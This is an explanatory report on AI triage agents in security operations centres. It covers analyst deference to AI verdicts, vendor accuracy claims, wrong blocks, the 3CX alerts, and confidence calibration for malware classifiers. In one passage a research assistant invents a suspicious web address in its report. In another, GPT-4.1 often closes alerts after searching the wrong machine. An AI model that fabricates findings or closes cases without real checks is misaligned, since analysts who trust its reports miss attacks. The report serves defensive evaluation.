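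The pay may also have encouraged deference. Analysts earned between $35 and $85 for good-faith work, depending on speed and accuracy, with four points for each malicious email they identified and one for each harmless email. An analyst who agreed with every "not malicious" verdict would have scored 19 points on those 20 emails. At the published error rates, the Aware group averaged about 18.5 and the control group about 15.7, so agreeing was quicker and scored better. Calling this deference a bias assumes that missing an attack is much more than four times as harmful as a false alarm, which is true in many organisations but wasn't true in the trial.

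### What the agent did for productivity

Bono's main measure of productivity is the number of malicious emails an analyst correctly identifies per minute. It assumes a resolve-benign workflow, so analysts read only the emails that the agent flags. (The Aware group read all 25 emails, and Bono then calculated what would have happened if it had read only the flagged ones.)

On the original sample, where 12% of emails were malicious and the agent made no errors, analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. By the published rates, that is about one every four minutes instead of one every 25. The gain fell to 5.0 times when the agent's precision and recall were 80%, and to 3.1 times when the share of malicious emails was also raised to 20%. The 5.0 figure is the most realistic for a SOC, since 80% is roughly what Microsoft measures and attacks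 rarely make up a fifth of a queue.

Most of the gain came from analysts not reading the emails that the agent had cleared. Bono applied the same calculation to the Blind group, whose members didn't know about the AI, and attributed 83% of the 6.5-fold gain to the shorter queue and 17% to the verdicts and explanations.

Accuracy, measured by F1 score, also rose from 0.53 to 0.93 with the error-free agent and to 0.77 with the 80% agent, mainly because analysts had fewer harmless emails to misjudge.

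The productivity measure ignores one kind of failure entirely. For analysts with the agent, it is

malicious emails found per minute = (precision × share of correctly flagged emails that analysts confirm) / average minutes per flagged email

This measure leaves out the agent's recall. An agent that flagged one attack in ten and closed the other nine would score as well as an equally precise agent that flagged all ten. The harm from resolve-benign has to be judged by recall instead, and the trial's result there is less favorable. Analysts caught 79% of the malicious emails without AI, but 70% with an 80% agent and resolve-benign.

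Adjusted for the analysts' experience, the estimated loss is four points, which isn't statistically significant. Bono treats this as no loss of protection. But the estimate exceeds the paper's own example of an acceptable change, three points either way, and is uncertain enough that the true loss could be larger or zero.

### The case for closing benign verdicts unread

Bono argues that the trial supports resolve-benign. Analysts who can see the agent's verdicts are as careful as anyone with the emails it flags, but they mostly agree with it about the others. Reading those other emails takes analysts a lot of time and adds little protection, so a SOC should let the agent close them and spend the time elsewhere.

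The published rates allow a test of this argument, though the following calculation is not in the paper. If an agent with 80% precision and recall triages 100 malicious emails and 745 harmless ones, the same proportion as in the sample, it flags 80 malicious and 20 harmless emails. It clears the other 745, of which 20 are attacks.

| Workflow | Attacks caught (of 100) | Harmless emails called malicious | Analyst hours |
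|---|---|---|---|
| Resolve-benign | about 70 | about 11 | about 4 |
| Analysts read everything and see the verdicts | about 81 | about 112 | about 27 |
| Analysts read the cleared emails without seeing verdicts | about 87 | about 265 | about 34 |
| No AI | about 82 | about 263 | about 33 |

The 81 consists of 88% of the 80 flagged attacks, which is 70, plus 54% of the 20 cleared ones, which is 11. The 87 uses the control group's success rate of 83% on those 20 instead. (The last row gives 82 where the paper reports 79% recall for the control group, a difference that shows how far such figures can be off.)

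Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts still caught more than half of its misses when they read the emails it had cleared. Reading those 745 emails would take about 23 hours, or about two hours for each additional attack found. Without the verdicts, analysts would take about 30 hours and find 17 attacks, which is slightly less time per attack. They would also raise about 250 more false alarms, each of which someone would have to sort out.

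Whether two hours per attack is too long depends on what else the analysts could do with the time. They find about 16 attacks an hour among the flagged emails, but they finish those in four hours and must then choose between the cleared emails and the SOC's other work. A team that leaves a quarter or more of its alerts unread may well find attacks faster in those alerts, but a team with time to spare, or one whose attackers mostly arrive by email, may not. Bono's argument is more convincing as a reason to give the second reading lower priority than as a claim that it has no value.

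Bono's explanation for the low value of review also suggests a remedy he didn't consider. Analysts missed more of the cleared attacks when they could see that the AI had cleared them, so a SOC could hide the verdict, as some audits do. The 87 is probably an upper limit for such a scheme, though. Bono made his planted misses from emails that the agent had recognised as malicious, and the emails that really mislead an agent are probably harder for people too. Attacks also made up 20% of the trial queue but would be less than 3% of the cleared emails, and an analyst who knows that a pile contains only cleared emails can guess the verdicts without seeing them.

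The tradeoff depends on the agent's recall. If it caught 95% of attacks, only five of every 100 would remain in the cleared pile. Analysts reading that pile with the verdicts visible would find about three of them, spending eight hours on each one found. At the same rates, resolve-benign catches as many attacks as analysts without AI once the agent's recall reaches about 93%. The agent in the trial caught 11 out of 11, but an agent with a true recall of 76% would do that about one time in 20. The trial therefore supports resolve-benign for an agent considerably better than the one Microsoft measured at 80%. With that agent, a SOC would miss more attacks but save a lot of time.

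All these figures are based on 11 malicious emails, and the planted misses were drawn from the same emails, so a few unusual messages could have changed the results. Microsoft was testing its own product before general release, and Bono expects later versions to be more accurate. Emails are also unusually easy to check, because a screenshot of a fake login page settles many cases in a minute or two.

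### What analysts do with an assistant on real tickets

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, September 2026) describes a study of analysts at work, without planted errors. The researchers built an AI assistant while two of them worked for 14 months as analysts in a university's SOC. The assistant looks up logs and reputation services, then drafts a report with a verdict and a recommended action, but it can't close tickets. Six of the more experienced analysts used it when they chose to, and the researchers compared its drafts with the reports the analysts filed on 108 tickets.

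The analysts reused the AI's text on 91% of the tickets but kept its verdict on only 67%. They dropped its recommended action on 34 tickets and never added one it had not proposed. The researchers take these changes as evidence that the analysts did not trust the AI blindly.

The disagreements ran almost entirely one way. The table is calculated from the published counts.

| Assistant's verdict | Tickets | Analyst closed as benign | Analyst closed as uncertain | Analyst closed as malicious |
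|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious | 30 | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Analysts changed none of the 38 benign verdicts. In 34 of the 36 cases where they disagreed with the assistant, they moved the ticket toward benign. This fits what the Aware group did in Microsoft's trial, though all 38 verdicts may have been correct. Nobody checked the tickets independently, and the analysts chose which ones to give to the assistant.

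Many of the changes look justified. Of the 26 uncertain tickets that analysts closed as benign, 15 involved a network tunnelling service that students often run on their own devices, which the analysts knew and the assistant couldn't look up. Of the seven verdicts that analysts changed from malicious to benign, the researchers consider one a clear mistake by the assistant and the others matters of judgment. In four of them, the firewall had already blocked the traffic. Still, if the assistant errs toward suspicion and analysts only change its verdicts toward benign, they won't catch the attacks it misses.

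In one case, the assistant's draft named a suspicious web address that appeared neither in the alert nor in any search result. Nothing in the draft distinguished it from a real finding, and the analyst learned that the assistant had made it up only by asking where it came from. Analysts sent the assistant a follow-up message on only 17 of the 108 tickets, so a similar error could have gone unnoticed on another ticket.

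The analysts ran 1.4% of the SOC's tickets through the assistant in the first four weeks and 48% in the last four. They estimated that it saved them 30 to 50% of their time. One said in the final weeks that they no longer worked tickets without it. The researchers leave open how trust might change if management formally approved the tool. These analysts used it at their own risk, so some caution was to be expected.

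Analysts who have a general chatbot but no assistant that gives verdicts seem to ask the chatbot for help more than for verdicts. CSIRO (2025), Australia's national science agency, analysed ten months of data from the security company eSentire, where 45 analysts asked ChatGPT-4 more than 3,000 questions, mostly for routine, low-risk tasks such as interpreting technical data. Analysts have less choice about how to use the AI when a product gives a verdict with every alert.

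### What makes a verdict convincing

People sometimes accept a wrong answer because its explanation looks good. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes research in which people took the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and didn't weigh its content. It also describes a study of brain imaging in which GPT-4's detailed, fluent reasoning led people to defer even when its recommendation was wrong. The planted misses in Microsoft's trial came with explanations of this kind, taken from real clearances.

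According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. Consistent with this, the university's analysts largely ignored the assistant's first version, which described its look-ups in words, and started using it after the researchers added screenshots of the pages it had consulted. A screenshot comes from the outside service and the model can't invent it, so it proves that a look-up happened and what it returned, but not that the assistant looked in the right place. An agent that searches the wrong machine, finds nothing and closes the alert, as GPT-4.1 often did in ALERT-BENCH, could attach genuine screenshots.

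The AI's wording and its early accuracy also affect whether people accept its advice. Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, had people triage simulated alerts with an AI whose advice was sometimes misleading. Participants accepted recommendations more often when the system phrased them assertively. Those who saw a run of correct advice early on moved toward accepting it almost automatically, while those who saw a bad recommendation early kept checking and overriding the system even after its advice improved. The paper reports no sample size or effect sizes, and not all participants were analysts, so it supports the direction of these effects but not their strength.

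If early impressions last, the order in which a new tool makes its mistakes could determine how an analyst treats it for months. An analyst who finds that the tool's first 50 closures were all correct has little reason to look hard at the 51st, even if the tool misses one attack in five.

### What security staff say about their own trust

For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations, including analysts, engineers, managers and red-teamers (staff who test defences by attacking them). Participants rated five risks of using language models in a SOC, and they rated over-reliance highest in almost every interview, mainly because it leads to missed attacks. One security chief described the change as "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks."

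A few interviewees admitted that they don't always check a model's output. Others explained why analysts stop checking: heavy workloads, fatigue, lack of expertise, habit, and a weaker sense of personal responsibility when a machine shares the decision. A SOC manager described how analysts skip one review because the tool has been working well, then gradually skip more, until the model is making the decisions without anyone having noticed the change. A majority wanted models to err on the side of false alarms, with people making the final check.

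The trial gives some reason to question that preference. A cautious model sensibly shifts errors from the verdicts that analysts trust to the ones they examine. But analysts in the trial confirmed 54% of planted false alarms, and a model that raises many more false alarms uses up the time needed to check them. Some interviewees thought models were most useful to junior staff, while others said that only experts can reliably spot the models' errors.

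In interviews, people report what they believe and are willing to admit, and these participants had volunteered to talk about language models. The researchers call for an experiment comparing senior and junior analysts under time pressure. Tilbury and Flowerday recommend training analysts in how the automated systems work and regularly appraising the systems' performance. They present these as conditions for success but did not test whether the measures reduce the bias.

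### Smaller experiments, and analysts who read code

Studies that don't deliberately include wrong AI verdicts usually find that AI helps. Dropzone AI, which sells an AI agent for SOCs, reports on a Cloud Security Alliance study in which 148 participants investigated two alerts, some with its product and some without. Those with it were 22 to 29% more likely to reach the correct conclusion and finished 45 to 61% faster. Dropzone mentions no cases in which the AI was wrong, so the figures measure only how much the AI helps when its verdict is right.

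*Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, 2025) tested 58 people on phishing emails or network intrusions. Working with a language model reduced false positives in the email task, as the verdicts did in Microsoft's trial, and missed attacks in the intrusion task. Participants relied on the model more in the complex task, where they were less able to check it, and a definite tone affected how much they trusted it.

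Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025), in *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, conclude that models can increase automation bias on difficult security tasks. Their evidence is thin. They compared 11 master's students without a model with ten who could use one. The model helped a great deal on easy questions, where 88% of the students using it recognised a legitimate email, compared with 18% of the others. The evidence of harm on hard tasks comes largely from one question about defence strategies, which several students with a model answered wrongly. The paper also states that students with a model often matched one strategy to the wrong threats, but its chart shows all of them giving the same, reasonable answer.

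EURECOM's *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025) summarises the closest experiment to malware analysis, which the French research institute ran with Arizona State University and the University of Padua. Each of 48 reverse engineers, half of them novices, solved one challenge with a language model and one without. Novices understood the program nearly twice as fast with the model, but experts saw no significant overall gain.

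In about a fifth of the sessions, participants followed a false lead from the model, such as a security flaw that wasn't there, and took up to twice as long. Experts often followed these leads too. These are errors of commission, which Microsoft's trial did not find. The two results are compatible because disproving a suspicion takes a minute for an email but can take an hour for a compiled program.

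The participants looked for flaws and explained code. They did not have to decide whether a program was malicious, and the experiment did not test what they would do after a model called a malicious file harmless. If people rely on a verdict more when it is hard to check, analysts should be more likely to accept a wrong "harmless" verdict on a program than on an email. This prediction is based on the email trial and the research on explanations, and no published experiment has yet tested it with malware analysts.

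## What has happened where organisations acted on such verdicts?

In a working SOC, unlike in an experiment with planted errors, a wrong verdict becomes known only if somebody notices it. Most publicly reported errors are therefore wrong blocks, such as legitimate email sent to quarantine. No published report appears to identify a real intrusion that an AI triage agent closed as benign, though agents wrongly closed real attacks in nearly every test described above.

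### What products may do without asking

By late 2026, security products could close alerts, quarantine email and files, cut computers off from the network and suspend user accounts without anyone's prior approval, though each product had its own limits. In late 2025 Microsoft made its triage agent generally available for emails that employees report. According to Microsoft's documentation, the agent needs permission to manage alerts but only to read email. So it can close a phishing report, but it has no permission to delete the message.

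The agent's preview version covers 57 types of cloud alert. Some of them point to an attack well under way, such as an attempt to disable security tools or a "reverse shell", a connection that lets an outsider run commands on a machine. When the agent wrongly closes one of these alerts, analysts can't yet teach it from the mistake, because the feedback function works only for email. Microsoft lists daily activity, average triage time and computing capacity used as the measures on the agent's performance page. These don't include an error rate, so a SOC that wants one has to measure it itself.

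Software takes more drastic steps when it classifies activity as an attack in progress. Microsoft's automatic attack disruption combines signals from devices, accounts and email into one incident and identifies the machines and accounts the attacker controls. It can then immediately block a computer's communication with others or disable a user's account. The models behind it include decision trees, neural networks and small language models. Analysts can undo every action. Customers can exempt particular machines and accounts, though Microsoft advises against it.

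A preview feature goes further and isolates a compromised computer from nearly all network traffic except its link to the security service. SC Media reports that it works only on employee workstations enrolled in Microsoft's product. In TechRepublic's *Microsoft Defender 365*, Microsoft's Tamir warned that isolating machines over a false ransomware alarm would significantly disrupt operations, so the company excluded key systems from the feature. According to CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026), a SANS paper warns that an attacker could, under certain conditions, turn automatic containment against an organisation's own accounts.

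Microsoft (2026) announced that its email filter would also quarantine messages it identifies as prompt injection (attempts to manipulate an AI), treating them as high-confidence phishing. The setting is on by default for eligible customers, and Microsoft planned the worldwide release for October 2026. The filter might also quarantine a security newsletter that quotes an injection attempt.

Other vendors leave more of the choice to the customer. CrowdStrike (2025) sells an agent, Charlotte AI, that classifies alerts from monitored computers as true or false positives. Customers decide which actions, such as containing a machine, then run automatically.

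It is hard to say how many organisations use these powers. *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) reports a survey by the vendor Dropzone AI in which 39% of respondents had AI in full production in their SOC. The same share used it for autonomous investigations, but a person may still make the final decision in those. *Guide helps organizations evaluate AI in security operations centers* (SC Media, 2026) reports that the research firm Gartner placed AI SOC agents at the "Peak of Inflated Expectations" in 2026. It also describes a buyers' guide, written by the vendor Prophet Security with former Gartner analysts, that recommends leaving critical actions to people.

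### What the vendors' accuracy figures measure

Microsoft reports 99% precision for automatic containment, so at most about one containment in 100 should hit a machine or account that no attacker controls. Precision is a sensible measure here because alerts about an attack the software fails to contain can still reach analysts, so a miss does less harm than it does when an agent closes the alert. But Microsoft decides which containments were correct by combining its own models' output with its experts' classifications, so the 99% partly depends on the system's own judgement. The figure is also an average, and a customer whose administrators use tools that resemble an attacker's could see many more errors.

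CrowdStrike's figure is harder to interpret because it measures agreement with the company's own expert analysts. CrowdStrike announced that Charlotte AI matched their triage decisions more than 98% of the time, and later marketed this in a datasheet as "+98% accuracy". This measure counts shared mistakes as correct, and the software and analysts are likely to share some because CrowdStrike trained the software on millions of such triage decisions.

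The figure is also a poor measure of missed attacks. If the analysts judged 2% of alerts to be real, a program that closed every alert unread would also reach 98%. Charlotte AI presumably catches far more attacks than such a program would, but confirming that would require a separate figure for recall.

Claims about saved time also don't measure whether the verdicts were correct. CrowdStrike calculated its estimate of more than 40 hours saved a week by multiplying the number of alerts triaged by five minutes, which implies about 480 alerts a week. In a customer story, Microsoft reports that St. Luke's University Health Network, an American hospital group, saves nearly 200 hours a month because the triage agent handles thousands of false-positive phishing reports. Some of those reports may have been real phishing, which would not change the number of hours saved.

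Outsiders have tested commercial antivirus engines, but there seems to be no comparable test of a commercial triage agent's miss rate. The most informative evidence on such an agent is still Bono's trial at Microsoft.

### Email, links and certificates blocked by mistake

Most of the well-documented recent wrong blocks involve Microsoft, which assigns reference numbers to faults in its online services and explains them to customers, who often repost the explanations. The table lists six since April 2025.

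| Start | What the software wrongly blocked or flagged | Duration | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 April 2025 | Email with Adobe links | 50 hours | Machine-learning model |
| 25 April 2025 | Email from Gmail accounts | About six days | Machine-learning model |
| 26 November 2025 | Two of Windows' own processes | At least a day | Faulty detection update |
| 5 February 2026 | Legitimate email | Seven and a half days | Updated rule for web addresses |
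| 30 April 2026 | Trusted security certificates | Fixed by 4 May | Overly broad detection logic |
| 2 September 2026 | Google Search links | Seven and a half hours | "Inaccurate" threat detection |

Microsoft named machine learning as the cause of only the first two. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft fixes annoying bug which marked Adobe emails as spam*, the model misjudged the Adobe messages because they resembled those used in spam attacks. Over the same period, ANY.RUN, a service that analyses suspicious files and links, received a surge of links to personal Adobe documents, which it traced to Microsoft's Defender software wrongly flagging them as malicious. Users seeking a second opinion uploaded more than a thousand files containing sensitive data from hundreds of companies, and ANY.RUN made the analyses private to stop the leak.

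The Gmail fault began a day after the Adobe one ended. BornCity's *Exchange Online* (2025) reports that Microsoft fixed it by returning to the previous version of the model. Hiroshima University's *M365 Service Status* (2025), a log of faults affecting the university, shows service restored on 2 May. Until then, administrators could write rules to let Gmail messages through, but such rules can also admit spam that the filter would have caught.

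The longest of the six faults came from a conventional rule. Microsoft's *EX1227432* (2026) attributes it to an updated rule meant to catch more sophisticated spam and phishing. Microsoft released the quarantined messages, but some recipients may have waited a week for them.

TechSpot (2026) reports that the Google fault caused Microsoft's software to block search links in both email and Teams, its chat application. Microsoft hasn't said whether a machine-learning model was involved. Cybersecurity News' *Microsoft Anti-Spam Bug Blocks Users From Opening URLs* describes a similar fault, in which the anti-spam service flagged web addresses that contained other web addresses.

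The certificate error did more damage to the computers themselves. Windows uses a list of root certificates to decide which websites and programs to trust. Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft Defender Flags DigiCert Certificates as Malware*, explains that attackers had obtained certificates from DigiCert, a company that issues them, and that Microsoft quickly added a detection to protect its customers. The detection also matched DigiCert's legitimate root certificates. iTnews' *Defender yanks root certs as Windows updates blocks backups* reports that Defender rated two of them "severe" threats and quarantined them. Some organisations believed the alert and rebuilt entire systems that were not infected. A later update corrected the detection, but those organisations had already lost the time they spent rebuilding.

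In the November 2025 case, York University's *Microsoft Defender False Positive Detections on PowerShell and svchost* (2025) reports that staff computers showed repeated warnings and that webcams may have been disabled.

Such errors long predate AI triage agents. In 2010 a faulty signature in an update caused McAfee's antivirus software to quarantine a Windows system file, which left many computers restarting in a loop. After an update in 2022, Microsoft Defender wrongly flagged Slack, Chrome and Edge as ransomware, according to IT Pro's *Microsoft Defender causes 'mass confusion' after legitimate apps trigger ransomware alerts*.

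In all these cases, a vendor shipped a bad model or rule, and every customer who received it got the same error at the same time. An analyst who misjudges an email affects only that message. An average false-positive rate does not show this difference. Suppose a filter wrongly quarantines one legitimate message in 10,000 in a normal week and one in 20 during a single bad week. Its average for the year is about one in 1,000, which sounds acceptable but is ten times the normal rate and a fiftieth of the rate in the bad week.

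### The 3CX alerts

This history gives people reason to doubt a sudden alarm about familiar software. Even so, text/plain's *Security Software False Positives* (2026) advises extreme care before concluding that a detection is wrong, because attackers work hard to make malicious files look legitimate. In March 2023, 3CX's customers and staff had to decide whether an alarm about its software was false, and the alarm was correct.

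3CX makes software for business phone calls over the internet. It has more than 600,000 customers and 12 million daily users, according to *3CX knew its app was flagged as malicious but took no action* (Goodin, 2023). On 22 March a customer wrote on the company's forum that the security product SentinelOne was flagging an update to the desktop app, and asked whether other vendors' products were too. 3CX's support team knew about the alerts but took no action for a week, until the company learned that attackers had tampered with its software.

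SentinelOne (2023) reports a spike in detections from the same day. Its product classified the installers by their behaviour, stopped them from running and quarantined them by default. For customers who kept that default, an unreviewed verdict blocked the attack. Customers who treated the alerts as false positives and let the app run removed that protection. The number of customers who did so can't be determined from the forum thread.

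Dismissing such an alert is usually correct, which makes it easy to dismiss a real one by mistake. In a made-up example, one software update in 10,000 is malicious, and a detector catches 90% of the malicious ones but wrongly flags one harmless update in 1,000. Only about 8% of its alerts on updates would be correct, so an administrator who dismissed all of them would be right about eleven times out of twelve.

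The answer to the customer's question couldn't settle whether the alert was a mistake. If no other security product raises the alert, it may be a mistake, or the product that raised it may be the first to detect a new attack, as one VirusTotal vendor was with the backdoor variant that Project Ire later identified. Simultaneous reports from many customers don't settle it either, because a bad detection rule and a compromised update can both reach many customers at once.

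Evidence about what the program did was more useful. SentinelOne found that the app downloaded icon files containing hidden data, the first steps in a chain that ended with a component for stealing information. A phone application should not need to do any of this. But checking a program's behaviour takes an analyst much longer than reading a forum thread, and most organisations using 3CX probably had nobody who could do it.

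The DigiCert alert looked much like the 3CX one to an administrator. Both were severe warnings about a trusted company's product that appeared on many computers at once. Administrators who believed the DigiCert alert rebuilt healthy systems, so the 3CX case doesn't show that people should always trust the machine.

The case does bear on AI agents that learn from analysts. Vuksan (2026), in *Faster Isn't the Same as Right*, uses it to argue that fast AI verdicts need stronger evidence before an agent closes an alert. An agent trained on past triage decisions will learn that alerts about well-known business software are nearly always false, because nearly all such alerts in its training data were. Microsoft's triage agent also stores analysts' corrections as lessons for similar emails. If an attacker took over a supplier's account, a lesson that the supplier's messages are legitimate would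 count towards clearing the attacker's emails. The agent treats lessons as supporting evidence, so other signs could still outweigh a lesson, but nobody has published a test of this.

### Why missed attacks rarely become public

Wrongly closed alerts bring no complaints, unlike wrong blocks, which a vendor has to explain to everyone affected. If the intruder is discovered months later, investigators have to find the closed alert among thousands of others, and the logs from the day of the alert may no longer exist.

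Even when investigators trace a breach to a mistaken verdict, the public may never hear of it. Companies that disclose a breach usually describe the data taken and the help on offer, but seldom explain how their SOC handled a particular alert. Publishing that detail would embarrass the company, and the vendor has no interest in publicising it. An outside report could also easily blame the team for not reviewing the agent's log, rather than the agent's verdict. The 3CX alerts became public because the attack reached customers around the world and one of them had asked about the alerts on an open forum.

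AI triage agents are also new. Microsoft's agent had been generally available for only about a year by December 2026, and many intrusions from that year are probably still unknown.

The lack of a public case is weak evidence that AI agents don't miss attacks. Suppose agents wrongly closed 1,000 real intrusions in a year, and each had a one-in-1,000 chance of becoming public with the triage error described. There would still be about a 37% chance of seeing no public case that year.

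Error rates can't be calculated for the wrong blocks either, because Microsoft described the scope of its faults only in terms such as "some users". It didn't give the number of legitimate messages the filter handled or the number it wrongly quarantined, so a week-long fault could have affected a few thousand messages or many millions. Microsoft's faults also don't show that its products are worse than those of vendors that publish less about their own faults.

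The causes are just as hard to compare. Two of the six faults in the table came from machine-learning models, and at least three from rules or detection updates. These counts don't show that models are safer than rules, because nobody has published how many changes of each kind Microsoft made over the period. The durations are firmer evidence. Correcting a wrong block took between seven and a half hours and seven and a half days, even with users complaining and the vendor's engineers working on a repair.

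## Does the AI's stated confidence show which verdicts to trust?

Missed attacks rarely produce complaints, so a SOC needs another way to find the closed incidents that deserve a second look. Many classifiers attach a confidence figure to each verdict, but in published tests wrong verdicts often don't come with low confidence. Language models' stated confidence usually separates right answers from wrong ones only somewhat better than chance. Malware classifiers' scores carry more information, but they can lose it as malware changes.

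### Stated confidence and observed accuracy

A classifier is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. To check this, a team collects verdicts on cases whose true answer it knows, groups them by stated confidence and counts the correct ones in each group. The table does this for 1,000 made-up verdicts.

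| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Correct | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 61 | 61% |
| 80% | 200 | 158 | 79% |
| 95% | 700 | 602 | 86% |

This classifier is well calibrated at 60% and 80% but overconfident at 95%, where it is wrong 14% of the time instead of 5%. Researchers often report the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and observed accuracy, weighted by the number of verdicts in each group. The gaps are 1, 1 and 9 points, so the error is 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.7 × 9 = 6.6 points, or 0.066.

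Calibration error is an average, so it can hide a complete failure on rare attacks. In the earlier example of 10,000 alerts containing 50 attacks, a program could close every alert unread with a stated confidence of 99.5%. It would be right 99.5% of the time, so its calibration error would be zero, but it would miss all 50 attacks. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) make the same point about malware classifiers in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*.

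A classifier's stated confidence can match its accuracy on average and still be far too high for one kind of alert. Suppose 40 of 10,000 alerts report that someone disabled a security tool, and 20 of those are attacks. A classifier that closes all 40 as benign with 99.5% confidence is right about only half of them, but 40 verdicts are too few to noticeably change an average over 10,000.

A SOC that wants to know which verdicts to recheck therefore needs the wrong verdicts to have lower confidence than the right ones, which calibration alone does not guarantee. The usual fix for poor calibration uses labelled past cases to fit a curve that converts each raw score into an observed frequency. This corrects the scores but normally leaves their order unchanged, so a wrong verdict that ranked near the top for confidence stays there.

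### How sure the AI must be before it closes an alert

Let p be the probability that an alert is an attack, C the cost of reviewing the alert and M the cost of missing an attack. The expected costs are

closing: p × M

reviewing: C

Reviewing is cheaper when p × M is greater than C, so a SOC should escalate when

p > C / M

If a missed attack costs as much as 100 reviews, the AI should close an alert only when the closure is at least 99% likely to be right. At 95%, there is a 5% chance of an attack, so closing the alert costs as much as five reviews on average, while having an analyst check it costs one.

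The rule assumes that the reviewer always recognises an attack. If reviewers catch only a share s of the attacks they see, the threshold becomes C / (s × M). In Microsoft's trial, analysts who saw a wrong "not malicious" verdict caught 54% of the attacks, which would raise the threshold from 1% to about 1.9%. The closure with 95% confidence would still need a review.

The same rule can test a whole pile of closures. In the example of 10,000 alerts, five of the 9,855 closures were attacks, a rate of about 0.05%. Closing them unread is cheaper on average unless a missed attack costs more than about 2,000 reviews, which is roughly 330 hours of work at ten minutes each. By contrast, 8% of the alerts that the best of the five agents closed in ALERT-BENCH were attacks. Closing those would make sense only if a miss cost less than about 12 reviews. (Attacks made up 18% of that sample, so the figure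 would be more favourable in an ordinary queue.)

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) uses a slightly different formula, C / (C + M), because it counts the cost of a review only when the alert turns out to be harmless. At ten to one, its threshold is 9.1% instead of 10%, and at 100 to one the two formulas give almost the same threshold.

Chowdhury and Tanvir tested their threshold on a public collection of network traffic with two conventional classifiers. With the common cut-off of 0.5, a logistic regression missed 23,693 attacks and raised 12,959 false alarms. With calibrated probabilities and the 9.1% threshold, it missed 2,286 attacks and raised 20,396 false alarms. The other classifier's misses fell from 27,400 to 77. Any classifier catches more attacks when its cut-off drops this far, so the test doesn't show how much the calibration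 contributed. They also escalate every alert with a probability between 45% and 55% as a precaution, but the 9.1% threshold already escalates those. No analysts took part, and the collection contains far more attacks than a SOC's queue.

A threshold of 1% is also hard to verify. An analyst who rereads 300 closures with the same stated confidence and finds no attack can conclude only that the true rate of missed attacks is probably below 1%. A SOC would need a sample of that size for each kind of alert it wanted to check. Ordinary work doesn't supply one, because analysts learn the truth mostly about the alerts that reach them.

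### Deciding only the confident cases

In selective classification, a classifier decides only the cases where its confidence is above a threshold and abstains on the rest, which a SOC can then send to analysts. The idea is old. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cites a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on the tradeoff between errors and rejections.

Coverage is the share of cases such a system decides, and selective risk is the share of those decisions that are wrong. Raising the confidence threshold lowers coverage and should also lower selective risk. Herzog and colleagues measured this for DeepDrebin, a neural network that detects malicious Android apps.

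| Share of apps decided | Wrong decisions among them |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4.6% |
| 25% | 3.9% |
| 10% | 3.8% |

The typical classifier in the test was wrong on about 8% of apps when it had to decide them all, so abstaining on the half it was less certain about removed many errors. Abstaining on far more apps brought little further improvement. The classifier makes the remaining errors with high confidence, and no practical threshold removes them.

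Filtering by confidence may also leave the easier cases to the machine. ClarAVy, a tool that names the family a malicious file belongs to, gives a confidence score with each name. *ClarAVy* (2025) reports that, on one labelled collection, names with a score of at least 70% were about 90% accurate, but warns that these files are probably less evasive or already well covered by antivirus products. If the same holds for alerts, analysts will receive a harder queue than before.

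### Rejecting uncertain malware verdicts as malware changes

Malware researchers took up selective classification because their classifiers become less reliable over time. As attackers write new malware families and developers update harmless apps, the files a classifier receives gradually stop resembling its training data, a problem researchers call concept drift. A system called Transcend is designed to detect files that a classifier can no longer judge reliably because of drift. *Transcending Transcend* (2020) introduced its successor, Transcendent, which has the same purpose.

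Transcendent compares each new file with known files from the class that the classifier chose. If the verdict is "malicious", it calculates the share of known malware that looks at least as unusual as the new file. A share of 2% means the file would be unusual for malware, so the verdict deserves little trust. Transcendent rejects a verdict if its share falls below a threshold, which it sets separately for the malicious and benign classes using labelled past files. In its tests, thresholds set to keep rejections under 15% rejected more than that once the malware had changed.

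In *DRMD*, McFadden, Foley and D'Onghia (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a classifier that either gives a verdict or abstains, in a single step. They reported better resistance to drift on Android malware collected over several years.

Herzog and colleagues have since compared 16 confidence scores, including those from DRMD and Transcendent, in an expanded version of their 2025 paper. They trained the classifiers on about 68,000 Android apps from 2021 and tested them month by month from July 2022 to December 2024. Each month they updated every classifier with the correct labels for 400 apps, mostly those it was least sure about. They also set a separate rule to reject about 400 apps a month, roughly 12% of the arrivals.

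Every classifier's F1 score fell by 0.8 to 1.6 points a month despite the updates. DRMD had the highest average F1, at only 43.5%. The 400 apps a classifier was least certain about in a month contained 17% to 31% of that month's errors, compared with 12% for 400 apps chosen at random. An analyst with time to check only those 400 would therefore have missed more than two thirds of the errors. DRMD was wrong about 13% of the apps in its most confident 1%, a higher error rate than it had across all apps.

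Rejecting uncertain apps lowered the F1 score on the remaining ones for nine of the 16 confidence scores. These classifiers were often unsure about malware they had correctly flagged, so rejection removed correct detections faster than errors. A SOC whose analysts examined the rejected apps would recover those detections, but the F1 figures don't include the analysts' work. All four versions of Transcendent gained six to seven points from rejection.

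The choice of score mattered even when the verdicts were identical. The classifier CADE gained 4.2 points when it rejected apps far from its known examples. When it used its ordinary output probability to decide which apps to reject, it lost 35.5 points and rejected about twice as many as planned.

The steady decline did not appear on three older Android collections, where accuracy mostly held steady or rose. But on one of them, DeepDrebin's F1 score improved by 1.8 points a month while its confidence scores got worse at distinguishing wrong verdicts from right ones. At the start, a wrong verdict had lower confidence than a right one 76% of the time. By the end, this had fallen to 46%, slightly worse than chance. A team that tracked only accuracy would have missed this. These results all come from Android apps labeled using antivirus scans, so the exact rates may not hold for Windows files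 or alerts.

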